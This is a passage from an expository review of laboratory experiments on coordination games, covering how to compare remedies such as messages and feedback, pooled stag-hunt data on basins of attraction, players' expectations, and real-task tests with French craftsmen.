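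Percentages do not solve the problem, because they depend on the fixed part of the pay. In the 1990 game, going from a common effort of 1 to 7 raised pay by 86%, from 70 to 130 cents. Weber subtracted 40 cents from every payoff for his growing groups, so the same change raised pay by 200%, from 30 to 90 cents. The subtraction might also change how people play, because it turns some low payoffs into losses. Devetag and Ortmann cite two studies suggesting that players of the stag hunt avoid actions that are certain to lose money, though the effect seems weak.

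Comparing the effects of messages raises a similar difficulty. Messages raised the share of efficient outcomes from 2% to 70% in the 800/800 game in Manchester, and from 16% to 86% in Charness's own games in Barcelona. The gains are almost the same in percentage points, but the first is a 35-fold increase and the second is about fivefold. In the last 11 rounds of the 1992 experiment, the share without messages was zero, so a percentage increase cannot be calculated.

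Agranov concludes from percentage increases that messages help more in pairs than in larger groups. For most of the stag hunts, these are increases in how often pairs reached the efficient outcome, but for the minimum-effort games they are based on individual effort, because most studies report that. An average effort of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 cannot rise by more than 75%, so part of the apparent advantage of pairs may come from the measure. Agranov also had to leave out Brandts and Cooper's managers, who changed the bonus as well as sending messages.

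Some studies avoid these problems by reporting earnings, as Riedl and colleagues did for partner choice. But a percentage gain in earnings still depends on the payoff table.

### What pooled data show

Pooling the original data from several experiments can put them on one scale. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) does this for the stag hunt, using eight earlier experiments with 970 people and 18 treatments. It includes only games in which players changed partners and could not send messages.

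They compared the games by the size of the risky action's "basin of attraction". This is the highest probability of the partner playing safe at which taking the risk is still worthwhile, or one minus the break-even chance. It can be calculated from what a player loses by leaving each equilibrium alone:

basin = (loss from leaving the efficient equilibrium) ÷ (sum of the losses from leaving each equilibrium)

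In the 1992 stag hunt, a player who deviates alone loses 200 points at the efficient equilibrium and 800 at the safe one, so the efficient equilibrium's basin of attraction is 200 ÷ (200 + 800), or 0.2.

People took the risk more often in games with a larger basin, and the relationship was stronger in round 8 than in round 1. But in games with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5, the share of people taking the risk in round 8 still ranged from 0% to 90% across treatments. Results differed widely even among games with a basin of exactly 0.2. This seems to be partly because players took the risk more often in experiments where they could expect to meet the same partner more times.

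This helps explain the dispute over how common failure is. Some researchers saw nearly universal failure and others saw mostly efficient play, and both reported their data correctly, but they had run different stag hunts. The pooled data do not give a typical failure rate either, because experimenters chose which games to run. In 72% of the treatments, the basin of attraction for stag was between 0.2 and one third, so players needed to be at least two thirds sure that their partner would choose stag for it to be the better choice.

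Dal Bó and colleagues then ran a new experiment at Brown University with a wider range of payoffs. In each of 15 rounds, students made choices in 16 stag hunts shown on one screen. By the last round, the share of students taking the risk ranged from 9% to 97% across the games. In one game with a basin of 0.57, more than 90% of students took the risk in one session and fewer than 20% did in another.

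Showing the games together also changed how people played them. In one game with a basin of 0.38, only 20% of students took the risk by the last round. When other students played this game by itself, significantly more took the risk, and the share rose with experience. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that 16 games at once were too complicated, so they tried single games with five actions instead of two. People played these much like those with two actions, which counts against that explanation. Rankin and colleagues had found high efficiency when people played many different games in a row, so variety does not have a consistent effect.

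Risk aversion did not explain the differences. Paying students in lottery tickets, which in theory makes them indifferent to risk, had no lasting effect on their choices. In the version published in 2021, Dal Bó and colleagues again stress the variation in behaviour and the importance of strategic uncertainty.

No comparable meta-analysis of minimum-effort games seems to have appeared. *Recent advances in experimental coordination games* (Cooper and Weber, 2020) is a selective survey of that research, not a statistical analysis. Gächter and colleagues cite it for the main features that help groups: communication, leadership, incentives, group size, choice of members and culture. A meta-analysis would have to do more than compare average effort in studies with and without a remedy, since those studies also differ in their payoffs and players. It would be safer to calculate each remedy's effect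 against the control group in the same study, then combine the results.

### Whether remedies change what people expect

Remedies can also be compared by whether they work for the same reason. If groups fail because of strategic uncertainty, a remedy should make players expect higher effort from one another. Few experimenters have measured these expectations throughout a game, but Feri, Gantner and colleagues did. Their 248 students in Innsbruck played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with either full or limited feedback, and in each round predicted the lowest effort among the other three members. A perfect prediction earned 100 points, and the reward fell with the square of the error.

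The cost of effort changed every ten rounds. The table shows averages for the first ten, in units of effort.

| | Low cost, full feedback | Low cost, limited feedback | High cost, full feedback | High cost, limited feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own effort above prediction, rounds 1–5 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Own effort above prediction, rounds 6–10 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Prediction above the others' actual minimum, rounds 1–5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

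On average, players predicted the others' minimum effort quite accurately, although errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Yet many chose more effort than the minimum they expected from the others. Feri and colleagues interpret this as leadership. These players seem to have accepted a loss to raise what the others would expect in the next round. Most groups that settled on a single effort level reached the maximum. Players who tried and failed to raise their group's effort tended to give up towards the end.

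Some of the effort above players' predictions may have been hedging. Suppose a player thinks the others' minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 130 to 150. The best prediction is 140, and at the high cost, an effort of 140 also earns the most on average. At the low cost, raising effort by one unit increases expected earnings as long as there is at least a 10% chance that the others' minimum will be that high, so the best effort is about 148. A player who cared only about the current round would therefore exceed their prediction by about eight units. Hedging explains less at the high cost, where players also chose more than they predicted, so leadership is a more convincing explanation there.

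Feri and colleagues estimate that raising a player's prediction of the group's minimum effort by one unit increased that player's own effort by about 0.7 to 0.8 units. They used players' earlier predictions and the group's earlier results to separate this from the reverse effect, in which choosing high effort makes players more optimistic.

Full feedback seems to have worked partly by raising expectations. Among players with the same previous minimum and effort, those with full feedback predicted a minimum about four to six units higher than those with limited feedback did, though the smaller estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Full feedback did not by itself make players choose effort further above the minimum they predicted.

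By contrast, when the cost of effort first changed, players went further above their predictions just afterwards, even in groups where effort had become more expensive. This looks like the burst of new attempts that other experimenters saw after an interruption. A remedy may therefore help by making people more optimistic, or by prompting them to try before they become more optimistic.

People who said they trusted strangers exceeded their predictions by more, while risk aversion made no clear difference. The experiment had no messages or choice of partners, so it does not show how those remedies work. Gächter and colleagues also estimate that expectations account for most of the success of groups of friends in coordinating.

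### Real tasks and working adults

In nearly all these experiments, "effort" is a number that students pick and pay for. Bortolotti, Devetag and Ortmann (2016), in *Group incentives or individual incentives?*, instead gave people an actual task and compared pay based on each person's own performance with pay based on the worst performance in the group. According to Lefebvre and Martin-Bonnel de Longchamp (2022), in *Knowledge acquisition or incentive to foster coordination?*, group pay was as effective as individual pay. If people had held back for fear that a teammate would do the same, group pay should have been less effective.

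Lefebvre and Martin-Bonnel de Longchamp ran a similar experiment with 36 French craftsmen who renovated buildings. On a building site, one badly done job can spoil everyone else's work. Nine of the craftsmen had taken a three-day course on energy renovation, which also taught them to coordinate their work with other trades.

The task was to count the ones in tables of ones and zeros. Each person first worked alone for five minutes, and the experimenters set a personal target at 90% of that speed. The craftsmen then did five two-minute rounds for individual pay, then five in groups of three. In the group rounds, everyone's pay depended on the member who did worst relative to their target.

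| Performance as a share of the target | Untrained, individual pay | Untrained, group pay | Trained, individual pay | Trained, group pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 122% | 132% | 142% | 143% |
| Worst in the group | 100% | 114% | 117% | 112% |

Group pay did not cause a collapse, and the untrained craftsmen did significantly better under it. But they always worked for individual pay first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. A round also ended once a person reached a second, higher target, which left the trained craftsmen less room to improve.

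Lefebvre and Martin-Bonnel de Longchamp suggest that training can substitute for group pay, but warn that they had only nine trained participants. The trained craftsmen were also ahead mainly under individual pay, where better coordination can't have helped them because nobody depended on anyone else. They had chosen to take the course, so they may have been more motivated to begin with.

In a final stage, the three members of each group worked one after another and had six minutes between them. Trained craftsmen who went first or second did less than they had under individual pay, perhaps to leave enough time for the last person. There were only three trained groups, so this evidence is tentative.

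These results show that paying people according to their group's weakest performance need not make them stop working, at least in small groups and over a few rounds. They don't show that the laboratory game exaggerates failure in firms, because participants with nothing else to do may give up almost nothing by continuing to count. The task would then resemble the 1990 treatment in which effort was free and coordination was easy. On a building site, careful work takes time that a craftsman could spend on another job.

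Neither experiment tested whether messages, competition or a choice of partners would help a crew that was already failing. Firms also differ from the laboratory in ways that could make coordination either harder or easier. In almost all the games, everyone gains equally from the efficient outcome, but messages helped much less in Agranov's stag hunt, where only one of the two players stood to gain from it.
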